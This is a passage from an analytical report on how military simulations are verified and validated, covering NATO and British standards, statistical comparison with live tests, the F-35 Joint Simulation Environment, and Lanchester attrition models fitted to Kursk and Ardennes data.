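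NATO is stricter about how simulators connect than about whether they have been validated. A standardisation agreement requires the High Level Architecture (HLA), a standard for exchanging data between linked simulators. A country joining a NATO exercise may therefore have to connect its simulator through HLA, but NATO's standards profile does not require it to show that anyone has validated the simulator's model.

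National experts decide what goes into the profile, and a new entry needs 75% of the votes cast. They are supposed to review each standard at least every three years and the whole profile every two. The current edition appears to date from September 2021 (NATO, 2021). A review doesn't have to produce a new edition, but this one predates most of the work on AI planners.

The US and GM-VV systems differ less in practice than in their rules. American users must obtain accreditation from a named authority, while under GM-VV the sponsor weighs a recommendation and decides. But a US service can accredit a simulator that its own staff wants to use, so in both systems the person who decides may also be the one who needs the simulation's results. The systems differ more in weapons testing, where American programmes on the oversight list face review from outside their service. GM-VV recommends independence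 in proportion to the risk, but it can't create an office with the power to require it.

### Britain's rules

Britain made the NATO guide part of its national policy. In November 2014, the Ministry of Defence replaced its own standard for verifying and validating simulations, Defence Standard 03-44, with GM-VV. The Defence Modelling & Simulation Office's *Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Standards Profile* (2025) lists the current standards. It follows NATO's profile as far as possible and keeps purely British variants to a minimum.

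The British profile gives each standard a status. "Mandated" means that a law, internal policy or contract requires compliance, and "current" means that the standard is up to date or in general use. Ten entries are mandated, including a file format for office documents, guidance on the safe use of virtual-reality equipment, and HLA. The two GM-VV volumes are marked only as "current".

They carry more force than the label suggests, because a project that can't comply with a listed standard has to ask for a waiver. Suppose a British headquarters wants to buy the supply simulator. It starts with the Defence Simulation Centre, the single point of contact for such requests, and has to follow the direction of the Modelling & Simulation Office. If it doesn't intend to use GM-VV, it must apply to a technical authority in its service for a waiver and explain how the proposal gives value for money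 across defence. Officials record any waiver in an assessment report.

Value for money is an odd test for deciding whether to skip validation. It suits a choice between two file formats, where the main drawback of an unusual one is that other projects can't reuse the data. The main risk of skipping validation is a wrong decision in a later operation, which won't appear in the project's budget. A sensible technical authority could take that risk into account, but the profile has no instruction to do so.

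The profile also does not specify how much validation is enough. The Defence Modelling & Simulation Office considers implementation the responsibility of each project. It also prefers standards that let users check their compliance objectively, and GM-VV fits that preference poorly. A team may tailor GM-VV to its budget and the risk, so the method, like the American instruction, leaves room for uneven effort.

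### Sharing evidence between allies

Allies can share a method easily, but much of the evidence is secret. The team in the supply example could probably show its convoy records to any NATO member. If the simulator also had to include an ally's air-defence missile, that ally might refuse to reveal the missile's range or the test firings its model is based on.

The owner of a missile simulation could share its main validation claims with another country and withhold the data behind them. It could state, for example, that the simulated hit rate falls within 15 percentage points of the rate in live firings, and name the purpose for which it accepted the model. This would reveal little about the missile, but the other country could not check whether the firings included low-flying targets or heavy jamming, which might matter for its own purpose. The owner can help by listing the conditions it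 did not test, although that list may itself be sensitive.

The owner could also keep the model on its own computers. In a federation, the other simulators would send it the positions of their aircraft and receive only hits and misses. A later NATO group, MSG-136, studied how to supply simulations as services over a network, which would suit this arrangement. But the answers can still reveal a secret. If a missile's range is between 0 and 200 kilometres, and the model always gives the same answer at the same distance, a user can find the range to within a kilometre in eight runs by halving the interval each time. This would take more runs if hits depended partly on chance. An AI planner that tried thousands of plans would collect enough answers without anyone intending to spy, so an owner might limit the number of runs, which would also limit the planner's training.

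For training, allies can avoid the problem by inventing a missile with plausible figures. Staff officers can practise their procedures against it, but a commander can't use the results to judge which of two real plans is better.

Common technical standards only partly make simulators consistent with each other. Britain mandates a SISO list of code numbers so that connected simulators identify a missile as the same type, but they may still give it different ranges. NATO acknowledged in 2018 that the existing standards for connecting simulators don't ensure that they interpret data the same way. A "damaged" truck might keep driving in one country's simulator and stop in another's.

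Sharing is easier when the subject is less secret and the tests are cheap to repeat. NATO is developing a standard for models of how ground vehicles cross terrain (NATO, 2021). It is meant to cover verification, validation, benchmarks and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far the results may be from the truth). A benchmark is a fixed test problem that several countries can run on their own models to compare results. The supply team could use such a model to predict truck speeds on wet ground, but there is no obvious equivalent for predicting an enemy commander's decisions.

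### Work on AI

Little public NATO work from 2025 or 2026 covers validating simulations that contain or train AI, and NATO appears to have no standard on the subject. The British profile of October 2025 has entries for cyber operations and space but none specific to AI, and its two validation guides still date from 2012 and 2013. NATO research groups often take several years to report and don't publish everything, so relevant work may be under way.

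A team could apply GM-VV to an AI planner's simulator today, since the method covers any model or simulation. The team would have to write the important claims itself, for example that the simulator stays accurate in the situations the planner steers toward, or that an AI-controlled enemy behaves like a real one. Because GM-VV is generic, it has no criteria for judging either claim.

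## Comparing a simulation with live tests

American accreditation and GM-VV both call for evidence that a simulator is accurate. The strongest evidence comes from live data, which are measurements from real equipment and people in tests, exercises or combat. For example, a team might fire real missiles, simulate the same firings and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because live firings differ from one another by chance, and a team can seldom afford enough of them to tell whether a mismatch comes from chance or from an error in the simulator.

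The Department of Defense's manual on simulations in weapons testing, DoDM 5000.102, has detailed rules for comparing a simulation with live tests. The statistical methods behind these rules apply to any simulator.

### Choosing measures and conditions

The team first chooses its response variables, the results it will measure in both the live tests and the simulator. For the air-campaign simulator, these might be the range at which a radar detects an aircraft and the distance by which a missile misses. A distance is usually more useful than a yes-or-no result, which would treat misses of 5 metres and 500 metres as the same even though the difference matters when judging a missile model.

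The team next chooses the test conditions, which should cover the operational envelope, the range of conditions over which it plans to use the simulation. If altitude, speed and jamming can each be low, medium or high, there are 27 combinations, more than most teams could afford to fly. Experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers ways to choose a smaller set. For example, nine flights can include every pair of settings, such as low altitude with heavy jamming, exactly once. However, the team can't tell from those nine flights whether low altitude, high speed and heavy jamming have a special effect when combined. The manual requires the team to describe any condition it leaves out or holds fixed that might change the results.

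A simulator can help testers choose what to test live even if its predictions are poor. *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (McGinnity, 2016), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a Navy facility that connects real torpedo guidance hardware to a simulated ocean. Its computers can't fully reproduce ocean conditions, which limits its accuracy. But testers can use it to find the most important of dozens of factors and focus their costly in-water shots on those.

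Each live trial then needs a simulated counterpart under the same conditions. *Statement by J. Michael Gilmore* (2016), Senate testimony by the head of DOT&E at the time, described the same principle for comparing the F-35 fighter with older aircraft. Both would fly the same mission, and testers would try to match the enemy force, the terrain, the supporting forces and the time available. Many other things vary in a large exercise, and nobody can control them. A team validating a simulator can partly make up for this by recording the actual conditions, such as the wind and the aircraft's height, and running the simulator with those values instead of the planned ones.

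### Systematic error and noise

A simple equation describes what the team is looking for:

live measurement = simulation output + systematic error + noise

The result of a live test is y = s(x) + δ(x) + ε, where x stands for the test conditions and s(x) is the simulator's average output under those conditions. The systematic error, or discrepancy, is δ(x), which stays the same every time the team repeats the test. The noise, ε, changes from one trial to the next and averages out to zero.

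Suppose the simulator's radar detects an aircraft at 100 kilometres on average, and four live flights give 88, 97, 91 and 92 kilometres. The live average is 92, so the best estimate of the discrepancy is −8 kilometres. The scatter around 92 is noise, and with only four flights, some of the 8-kilometre difference may be noise too. More flights would reduce this uncertainty, which shrinks with the square root of the number of flights, so four times as many would halve it.

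More test flights give a more precise estimate of the discrepancy between the simulator and the real radar, but they don't reduce it. If the simulator is wrong because its terrain data smooth out the hills, it will be just as wrong after a thousand flights. More simulator runs help even less, because they only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's average. A team could run the simulator a million times and estimate its average detection range as 100 kilometres, to within ten metres, while the real radar detects the aircraft at 92 kilometres.

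The discrepancy also depends on the conditions. Subtracting 8 kilometres from every simulator result would correct the results for the conditions the team flew in, but could make them less accurate in other conditions.

The manual likewise divides uncertainty into statistical and systematic. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and falls as samples accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from constant but unknown errors, and more samples don't reduce it. Validation reports must estimate both, even where there may be no live data for comparison.

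One way to estimate systematic uncertainty is to vary the inputs whose values are uncertain. Intelligence analysts might put the range of an enemy missile between 80 and 120 kilometres. If the team runs the simulator across that interval, and losses go from 4 aircraft per 1,000 sorties to 9, the staff learns how much the losses depend on the missile's range. Another 500 runs at 100 kilometres would not have shown this. But the method only covers errors that somebody thought of. If everyone assumes that the enemy's launchers stay where they are, none of the runs will have launchers that move. The manual also allows Fermi estimates, rough calculations from educated guesses. These can catch a result that is wrong by a factor of ten, but they are too rough to catch a 10% error.

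### How many live shots a comparison needs

Before testing, the team should do a power analysis, which calculates the smallest sample that gives a good chance of detecting an error of a given size. Suppose the simulator predicts that a missile hits 60% of the time, and the true figure is 70%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the simulator is right, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it is wrong by this much. The number of live shots it needs is

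n = [1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much single shots vary. The calculation assumes that the team has run the simulator often enough to know its 60% exactly, so only the live shots add noise.

The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small error takes a great many shots. If the true hit rate were 65%, the team would need about 740. Real tests are usually much smaller. With 20 shots, the team would detect a ten-point error only about one time in nine. Even with the 43 shots that were enough to estimate a hit rate to within 15 points, it would detect a ten-point error only about a fifth of the time.

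This is another reason to measure distances where possible. If detection ranges typically vary by 8 kilometres from flight to flight, a little over 20 flights give an 80% chance of noticing a 5-kilometre error.

Small samples also make it easy to misread a pass. In the usual statistical test, the team assumes that the simulator matches reality and looks for evidence against it. McGinnity points out that this is backwards, since the team is supposed to show that the simulator is good. With very few live shots, a team will probably find "no significant difference" even if its simulator is poor.

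Suppose 28 of 43 live shots (65%) hit, and the simulator predicted 60%. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it is well within the 15-point margin that the air-campaign staff set. But with only 43 shots, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 79%, so the simulated rate could be 19 points too low. A safer criterion would require the whole interval, not just the measured rate, to be within 15 points of the simulated rate. The simulator would then fail until the team had fired more missiles, which is reasonable because 43 shots are too few to show whether it is accurate enough.

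### Finding where a simulator is wrong

A simulation can have large errors even when its average error is zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. McGinnity gives four pairs of live and simulated results: 15 and 9, 12 and 15, 6 and 12, and 9 and 6. The simulator is wrong in all four cases, but the differences of 6, −3, −6 and 3 average zero.

A better method is to put the live and simulated results into one statistical model, with a term for each condition and a term for whether the result came from a live test. Take a radar simulator that gives a detection range of 100 kilometres for high-flying aircraft and 40 for low-flying ones, when the live averages are 99 and 30. The model would be

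detection range = 100 − 1 × live − 60 × low − 9 × (live × low) + noise

Here "live" is 1 for a real flight and 0 for a simulated one, and "low" is 1 for a low-flying aircraft and 0 for a high-flying one. The discrepancy is 1 kilometre at high altitude and 10 at low altitude. The last coefficient, −9, reflects the simulator's extra 9 kilometres of error at low altitude. If the team had made nine high flights and one low one and averaged the differences, it would have found an error of 1.9 kilometres and might have passed the simulator for both altitudes.

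This method still needs enough data to tell a coefficient of −9 from noise. Sometimes a team can afford only one live shot in each condition. It can then run the simulator many times in that condition and work out how unusual the live result would be among the simulated ones. Suppose three missiles, each fired in a different condition, miss by distances that the simulator would match or exceed 10%, 8% and 12% of the time. None of these is alarming alone. A method named after the statistician Ronald Fisher combines them:

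−2 × (ln 0.10 + ln 0.08 + ln 0.12) ≈ 13.9

If the simulator were right, three shots would produce a total this large only about 3% of the time, so together they are fair evidence that something is wrong. The method doesn't show which condition is responsible, and a single shot that fits the simulator's predictions very poorly can determine the result.

The team should also compare how much the results vary. A simulator can produce the right average number of aircraft lost but too little variation between runs, and then a plan that occasionally ends in disaster will look dependable.

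### When live data run out

A validated simulator is reliable only in conditions like those of the tests. Using it elsewhere is extrapolation, and under the manual, teams should collect live data in a way that minimizes it. It can be hard to see where extrapolation begins. A team that flies at low altitude without jamming and at high altitude with heavy jamming might think it has covered both altitude and jamming, but it would have no data on low flight under heavy jamming.

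Where there are no live data, the team can ask experts, test how sensitive the results are to each input, or compare the simulator with a more detailed one. None of these is as good as a live test. Two simulators may agree because their developers relied on the same wrong intelligence report. Physical laws are a better guide where they apply. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling a radar's power should increase its detection range by about 19%. A team that has measured the range at one power can therefore calculate it for the other, though the result will be wrong if a hill hides the aircraft. No physical law can be used to predict how an enemy commander will react, which is one reason models of whole wars are harder to validate.

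If a team can't test the whole system, the manual lets it validate the parts and the connections between them. McGinnity gives the example of a laser that protects helicopters and other aircraft by jamming heat-seeking missiles. Testers can't fire live missiles at aircraft, so they use several facilities that each include some real equipment. At one, they test real missile seekers against real countermeasures. At an open-air range, they use devices that imitate the heat of a missile's exhaust. They use the same initial conditions at each facility so that they can combine the results into one complete engagement.

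As with linked campaign simulators, a simulation can be inaccurate even when each of its parts is accurate. Suppose a ship has two layers of defence, and each stops 80% of incoming missiles. If the layers fail independently, 4% get through both. If the same rough sea keeps both layers' sensors from detecting missiles, as many as 20% could get through. Tests of each layer alone can't distinguish these cases.

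According to the manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for part of the operational envelope. It sets no threshold for this, so the decision is a matter of judgement, often made under pressure from a programme that has no other means of testing.

### Why fitting data can't validate a model

The manual does not allow a team to validate a simulation with data used to "create, fit, or train it". Suppose a developer has the results of six missile firings and adjusts six numbers in the model, such as the missile's drag and the sensitivity of its seeker, until the simulation reproduces all six results. Because the developer adjusted the model to fit those results, the match is almost no evidence that the simulation would correctly predict a seventh firing.

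The same live data can be used to validate a simulation and then to improve it. The team uses the simulator to predict the result of a test, carries out the test and compares the two. The developer uses the new data to improve the model only after this comparison. The manual says programmes should repeat this cycle throughout a weapon's development.

Data used to correct or train a simulation cannot also validate it. If a team fires 180 missiles, finds a ten-point error and uses the results to fix it, the team needs new firings to check the fix. It could reserve half of the 180 missiles for this check, but 90 shots would detect a ten-point error only about half the time. This rule also applies to simulators with machine-learned parts. Their developers usually want as much training data as they can get, which leaves less for validation.

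### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 has the most detailed public record of a simulator being used in place of live tests. Its operational test had to show whether the fighter could survive and win against modern air defences, but US test ranges didn't have the newest enemy systems, or enough of them. Gilmore told the Senate that he had spent five years trying to improve the ranges and had secured some advanced threats for the F-35's tests, despite what he called resistance and bureaucratic delays. Testers could then use emulators that imitate enemy radar signals, but they still couldn't stage the dense, layered defences the F-35 might face in a war with a major power.

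The programme therefore planned to finish the test in a simulator. By law, DOT&E can't base its assessment of a weapon on simulation alone, so most of the mission trials took place on live ranges. The other 64 (42%) needed the simulator, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for fiscal 2022.

The first attempt failed. The aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was supposed to deliver a simulator called the Verification Simulation (VSim). DOT&E warned in an early report, *F-35 JSF*, that the programme might fail to validate it adequately. *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes a later DOT&E report that blamed inadequate leadership and management by both the programme office and the contractor. By then the programme had spent $250 million, and Lockheed Martin wanted much more to finish VSim.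 The government replaced it with its own Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland.

#### What the team had to validate

Real pilots fly the JSE from simulated cockpits. The simulated aircraft, known as "F-35-in-a-box", runs the fighter's own mission software. The JSE also models other aircraft, weapons, enemy missiles and radars, and the environment in which they operate. The validation team checked these components one by one and then tested whether they worked correctly together. By 19 October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass, and the team was concentrating on how the components interacted.

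The team could check the simulated F-35 against live flights. A pilot flies a mission on a range, another flies the same mission in the simulator against the same threat, and the simulated aircraft should respond much as the real one did. This works only for threats that the range can provide. The JSE's main purpose was to represent threats that the range could not provide, so the models that mattered most for the 64 trials were also the hardest to check. Validators would have had to rely largely on intelligence, tests of parts and physical calculations for these models. The public reports don't give the size of the remaining uncertainty.

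#### Three years of delay

Until October 2020 the F-35 programme expected to finish the trials in January 2021 and to decide that March on full-rate production, the formal step from limited manufacturing to building a weapon in quantity. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) reports that the programme gave up both dates because the test team had found in an August review that the simulator still had important technical problems. The simulator, called the Joint Simulation Environment, did not fully represent the F-35. Officials also blamed the pandemic and the technical complexity of the work. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) refused to waive or defer any of the tests it needed for its final report, and by March 2021 the programme had still not set a new date for the production decision.

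The F-35 programme asked Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute to review the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) project. They preliminarily found that the JSE was feasible, according to Defense Daily's *Lack of F-35 Full-Rate Production Decision Provides “Launching Point for Criticism of Program”*. The last live trial was a missile shot in June 2021. After that, the simulator was the main thing delaying the test's completion.

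In April 2022 the JSE had 32 deficiencies that the team had to fix before the trials. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) gives the example of a display that lost track of certain surface-to-air missiles under some conditions. Trials run with that fault would have measured how well pilots fight without seeing those missiles on their displays. In October 2022 DOT&E counted only two deficiencies that had to be fixed before the trials, but warned that further validation would probably uncover more. By February 2023 GAO counted six. The two offices may have counted differently, but the rise fits DOT&E's warning. A validation team that looks hard will keep finding faults, so a rising count can reflect thorough work, even though it may delay the trials.

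#### Accreditation and the trials for record

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report for fiscal 2023. The Air Force's operational test agency, AFOTEC, says it finalised the accreditation itself. The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, including some in the models of the F-35, the threats and the environment. DOT&E reviewed the team's workarounds, judged that the tests would be adequate and let them go ahead.

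The 64 trials consisted of 11 missions defending against enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on enemy fighters, ground targets and air defences. Pilots flew the last one on 21 September. The whole set took no more than three weeks, after years of preparation. No live range could have staged so many large battles so quickly, which is a good argument for simulation. But there were few trials of each type by the standards of a power analysis. If testers had recorded only wins and losses, the 11 missions against aircraft would have left an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way in the win rate. They recorded much more than that, which would have narrowed the uncertainty. They could not run each mission thousands of times, because every run needed pilots.

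It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the accreditation was sound. DOT&E could see the deficiencies and the evidence, and it had already resisted waivers for three years. But its final report is classified, so the public doesn't know what the limitations were, how the 65 deficiencies affected the results or how closely the JSE matched the live flights.

#### The effect on production

According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), DOT&E issued that report in February 2024, and the department approved full-rate production in March. The decision was originally scheduled for March 2012. The simulator caused only part of this twelve-year delay, since the aircraft had many other problems, but it was the main obstacle in the last few years.

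The delay had much less effect on production. By the time of the decision, Lockheed Martin had been building F-35s at or near the full rate for several years. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) found that the department planned to buy as many as 152 a year while it waited for the simulator, and warned that retrofit costs would grow with every aircraft built before testing ended. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 by May 2024. The validation team and DOT&E kept an unready simulator out of the official test, but by the time the simulator was ready, the test result could do little to change how many aircraft the department had bought.

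#### Keeping up with the aircraft

Accreditation in 2023 covered one version of the simulated F-35. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report calls it a baseline that the programme must keep updating as the aircraft and its weapons change. The version numbers suggest that the simulated aircraft was already old. Its label, 30S02, appears to correspond to software that testers flew in 2018 and 2019. Squadrons had received version 30R07 in May 2022, more than a year before the trials.

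The next version to be validated, 30S08, represents the software that the test squadrons began formally testing in September 2025. Engineers started installing 30S08 in the JSE in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report for fiscal 2025 describes a plan to have it running by the end of 2025 with only limited checks, continue verification and validation through fiscal 2026, and accredit it early in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A second site, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is due to have up to twelve F-35 cockpits and four for the F-22. The plan is to accredit the new version at both sites between July and September 2027.

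Even on this schedule, accreditation of the new version comes about two years after installation began, and the aircraft's software keeps changing in the meantime. The programme planned three iterations of the software version that 30S08 represents but needed at least thirteen. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one more F-35-in-a-box after a release due the following year. Testers can't use the JSE to evaluate a new version of the aircraft without a matching F-35-in-a-box, even if the old one was well validated.

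## Why models of whole campaigns are hard to validate

The F-35 validators could compare much of their simulator with live flights, but a team validating a campaign simulator can't stage a war. It has to use past wars as its referent, the body of knowledge about the real thing that it compares the simulation with. The comparison needs daily records of each side's strength and losses, and Bracken noted in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) that such two-sided histories are very rare.

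Each war also happened only once. Testers who fire a missile 43 times can see how much the results vary by chance. If a simulator predicts 60,000 casualties for a war that caused 80,000, nobody can rerun the war to find out whether 80,000 was typical or high by chance.

Much of what decides a campaign is hard to put into numbers. Davis and Blumenthal observed in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that ground-combat simulations typically made complex calculations of attrition, the loss of people and equipment over time, but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes in a database. They thought history showed that such "soft factors" do much to decide who wins. Politics is even harder to include. Hitler called off the German offensive at Kursk in July 1943 partly because the Allies had landed in Sicily, an event that a model of the fighting around Kursk would leave out.

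Errors also compound when a campaign model combines smaller models. Suppose an air-campaign simulator multiplies five quantities: aircraft ready to fly, sorties per aircraft, targets found per sortie, hits per target and damage per hit. Suppose too that validators have shown that the simulator's figure for each is within 10% of the real value. If all five are 10% too high, the simulator overstates the damage by 61%. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but these errors may share a cause, such as an assumption of good weather.

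Simple rules can also interact badly. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, describes work by his colleagues at RAND on attrition models in which one side withdraws once the enemy outnumbers it by a set ratio. Each rule may be reasonable alone, but together they made the results extremely sensitive to tiny changes in the inputs. If the threshold is 3 to 1, a force outnumbered 2.99 to 1 fights on but one outnumbered 3.01 to 1 retreats, and the two simulated campaigns have little in common from that day on.

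### Lanchester's square law

Many combat models calculate attrition with equations based on those that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1914. Suppose R red tanks and G green tanks fire at each other. Each red tank destroys r green tanks a day, and each green tank destroys g red ones:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

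rR² − gG² = constant

A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Making every tank twice as effective doubles the strength, while having twice as many tanks quadruples it.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) works through a battle with proportions roughly like those at Kursk. Green has 1,000 tanks and red has 2,000, but each green tank is three times as effective. If a red tank's effectiveness is set to 1, red's strength is 2,000², or 4 million, and green's is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. The difference of 1 million stays constant throughout the battle, so red wins with 1,000 tanks left.

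If green instead meets the red tanks in two separate groups of 1,000, green wins. In the first fight it has a strength of 3 million against 1 million, which leaves it with 2 million, or 816 tanks. These then beat the other 1,000 red tanks, with 577 left. The tanks are the same in both versions, and the winner depends on whether the red commander let green split his force, so a campaign model could have accurate figures for every tank and still predict the wrong winner.

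Lanchester had another law for unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood. There, a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, because shells hit more in a crowded area. Later analysts added a law in which losses depend only on a side's own numbers. One formula covers all three:

daily red losses = a × G^p × R^q

The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law for unaimed fire has p = 1 and q = 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1. If real battles followed one of these laws, analysts should be able to recover its exponents from the records.

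### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two databases made such a test possible. One, from 1989, covers the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945. The other, from 1996, covers 15 days of the battle of Kursk. The US Army's analysis centre and the Dupuy Institute compiled the Kursk database from German and Russian archives. It lists how many soldiers, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery pieces each side had and lost each day.

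Analysts first have to turn these lists into one number per side. Bracken counted a tank as 20 soldiers, a personnel carrier as 5 and an artillery piece as 40. He tried a grid of values for the exponents and coefficients and kept the set with the smallest squared errors in daily losses. For ten days of the Ardennes campaign, when he included an advantage for the attacker, he got p = 1 and q = 1, which is the linear law. Without that advantage he got p = 1.3 and q = 0.7. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the exponents by regression. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

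In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) applied several methods to the data from both battles and measured the fit with R². An R² of 1 means the formula reproduces every day's losses exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing each side's average daily loss for every day.

| Battle and units counted | Method | p | q | R² |
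|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kursk, all units | Bracken's grid search | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Kursk, only units in the fighting | Bracken's grid search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Kursk, only units in the fighting | Regression on logarithms | 0.57 | 1.69 | 0.55 |
| Kursk, only units in the fighting | Linear law imposed, each weapon counted as one soldier | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Ardennes, all units | Search over p and q | 1.4 | −2.6 | 0.57 |

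For the units in the fighting, the grid search and the regression used the same data and weights, but the grid search gave exponents closest to the square law and the regression gave exponents closer to the logarithmic law. The Ardennes result is stranger, because an exponent q of −2.6 implies that a side that doubled its own numbers would cut its losses by 84%.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why the fits differ so much. Very different exponents fit the data about equally well, so a small change in method can greatly change which exponents fit best. None of the three Lanchester laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. Single days also have a large effect. In the data for all units at Kursk, more than a third of the variation comes from Soviet losses on 12 July, the day of the tank battle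 at Prokhorovka.

Dinges's best result, an R² of 0.62, would be of limited use to a planner, because it depends on knowing which units fought each day. A historian can look this up, but a planner would have to predict it. The prediction matters because the Soviets had more than twice as many tanks as the Germans overall, but the Germans had more among the units that were fighting.

In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases based on what the Germans were doing: attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty defences, defending against the counterattack, and withdrawing. According to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), R² then rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, and also for a model that used only the average losses in each phase. Almost all the improvement came from knowing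 the type of fighting, and Lanchester's equations added nothing to it.

Pincombe and colleagues also found a reason for the poor fits. The tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). But for most of the battle the tonnage was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more shots. The equations also assume that troop numbers cause losses, but a commander who expects heavy losses may send more troops.

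A more recent variant fits better. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports an R² above 0.95 for German forces at Kursk, with errors below 0.5%, compared with 7% for an ordinary Lanchester model early in the battle. These figures appear to describe remaining strength rather than daily losses. Remaining strength is easier to match, because an army of several hundred thousand that loses a few thousand a day shrinks slowly. The figures also come from fitting the model to a known battle, not from predicting a new one.

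### Dupuy's approach

Dupuy started from history instead of equations. He gave each weapon a score, added up the scores on each side and adjusted the totals for the circumstances of the battle. Davis and Blumenthal considered him the leader in using history to inform broad combat models and described some evidence for this kind of adjustment. In past battles the raw ratio of forces had no relationship to the outcome, but the ratio of effective forces, adjusted for terrain, prepared positions, organisation and training, did matter.

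A combat model may depend on factors that nobody knows before the battle. Suppose 20,000 soldiers attack 10,000. The analyst multiplies the defenders by 1.5 for their trenches and 1.2 for rough ground, which makes 18,000, so the model favours the attack. But the attack fails. The analyst then decides that the defenders were also better trained, adds a factor of 1.2 and gets 21,600. The model now accounts for the result but didn't predict it. Davis and Blumenthal concluded that such models are sometimes better at describing past battles than at forecasting new ones.

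A fair test would fix every factor before anyone compared the model with the outcome, but tests of any kind are scarce for models of whole campaigns. The Army's Concepts Analysis Agency checked its campaign model, CEM, against the Ardennes database. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls this one of the few actual validations done outside the institute's own work. The agency has since stopped using CEM. According to the institute, nobody has validated a model against the Kursk database, although analysts used it to test Lanchester's equations, which "failed". The institute favors a rival approach, but the results of Lucas and Turkes mostly support its finding about the equations.

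### Ukraine as a referent

The war in Ukraine is the obvious candidate for a newer referent, since the battles in these tests are more than 80 years old. Volunteers at the website Oryx have counted destroyed and captured equipment from photographs and videos. The Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC have counted Russian deaths from obituaries and other public records. Both counts are minimums, and a rise in either may partly reflect better reporting.

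Besides losses, an analyst fitting Lanchester's equations has to know each side's strength every day, and preferably which units were fighting. Both governments have good reason to keep those details secret. The Kursk database needed the archives of both armies and appeared 53 years after the battle. An allied government might get Ukrainian records much sooner, but it would still have to estimate the Russian ones.

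With good data, an analyst could fit a model to one year of the war in Ukraine and use it to predict the next. This would be a demanding test, because drones changed the fighting so much from year to year, but passing it would not validate the model for other wars. Predicting losses along a static front in Donetsk would not test how the model represents aircraft carriers or supply lines across the Pacific. Davis and Blumenthal made a similar point in February 1991, during the war with Iraq. They welcomed the wealth of data from that war but expected it to be of limited value for the next generation of warfare.

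### The base of sand

Davis, a RAND analyst, and Blumenthal, a consultant to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, built military models themselves. They complained that the Defense Department was enthusiastic about faster computers and networked wargames but much less interested in whether the models inside them were right. Others had already made similar complaints. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch, who wanted to move talent from building models to gathering evidence. In 1980 GAO described the scientific understanding of conventional war as relatively primitive.

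Davis and Blumenthal gave examples of the consequences:

- In 1989 NATO wanted to know the smallest number of divisions that could hold its front. Analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and at first they neither discussed the uncertainty nor acknowledged that they disagreed.
- Officers in large wargames "learned" that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little credit to surprise and rapid manoeuvre.
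- In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts had models built almost entirely around American defence.

They blamed the way organisations chose models as well as the models themselves. A military office might accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one more quickly, or because its results matched a senior officer's impressions. They proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research and publish comparisons between models. They did not want the office to accredit models centrally because they thought this would lead to "bureaucratic mischief". Each study's sponsor would judge whether a model suited the study, much as under GM-VV.

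Not everyone accepts that the criticism still applies. In December 2018 the analysts Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published an article in *Phalanx* that the Dupuy Institute describes as partly a rebuttal. Modelling has changed since 1991, but the detailed tests on Kursk came after that date, and they found no reliable law for the part of war that modellers had worked on most.

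### What an unvalidated model is good for

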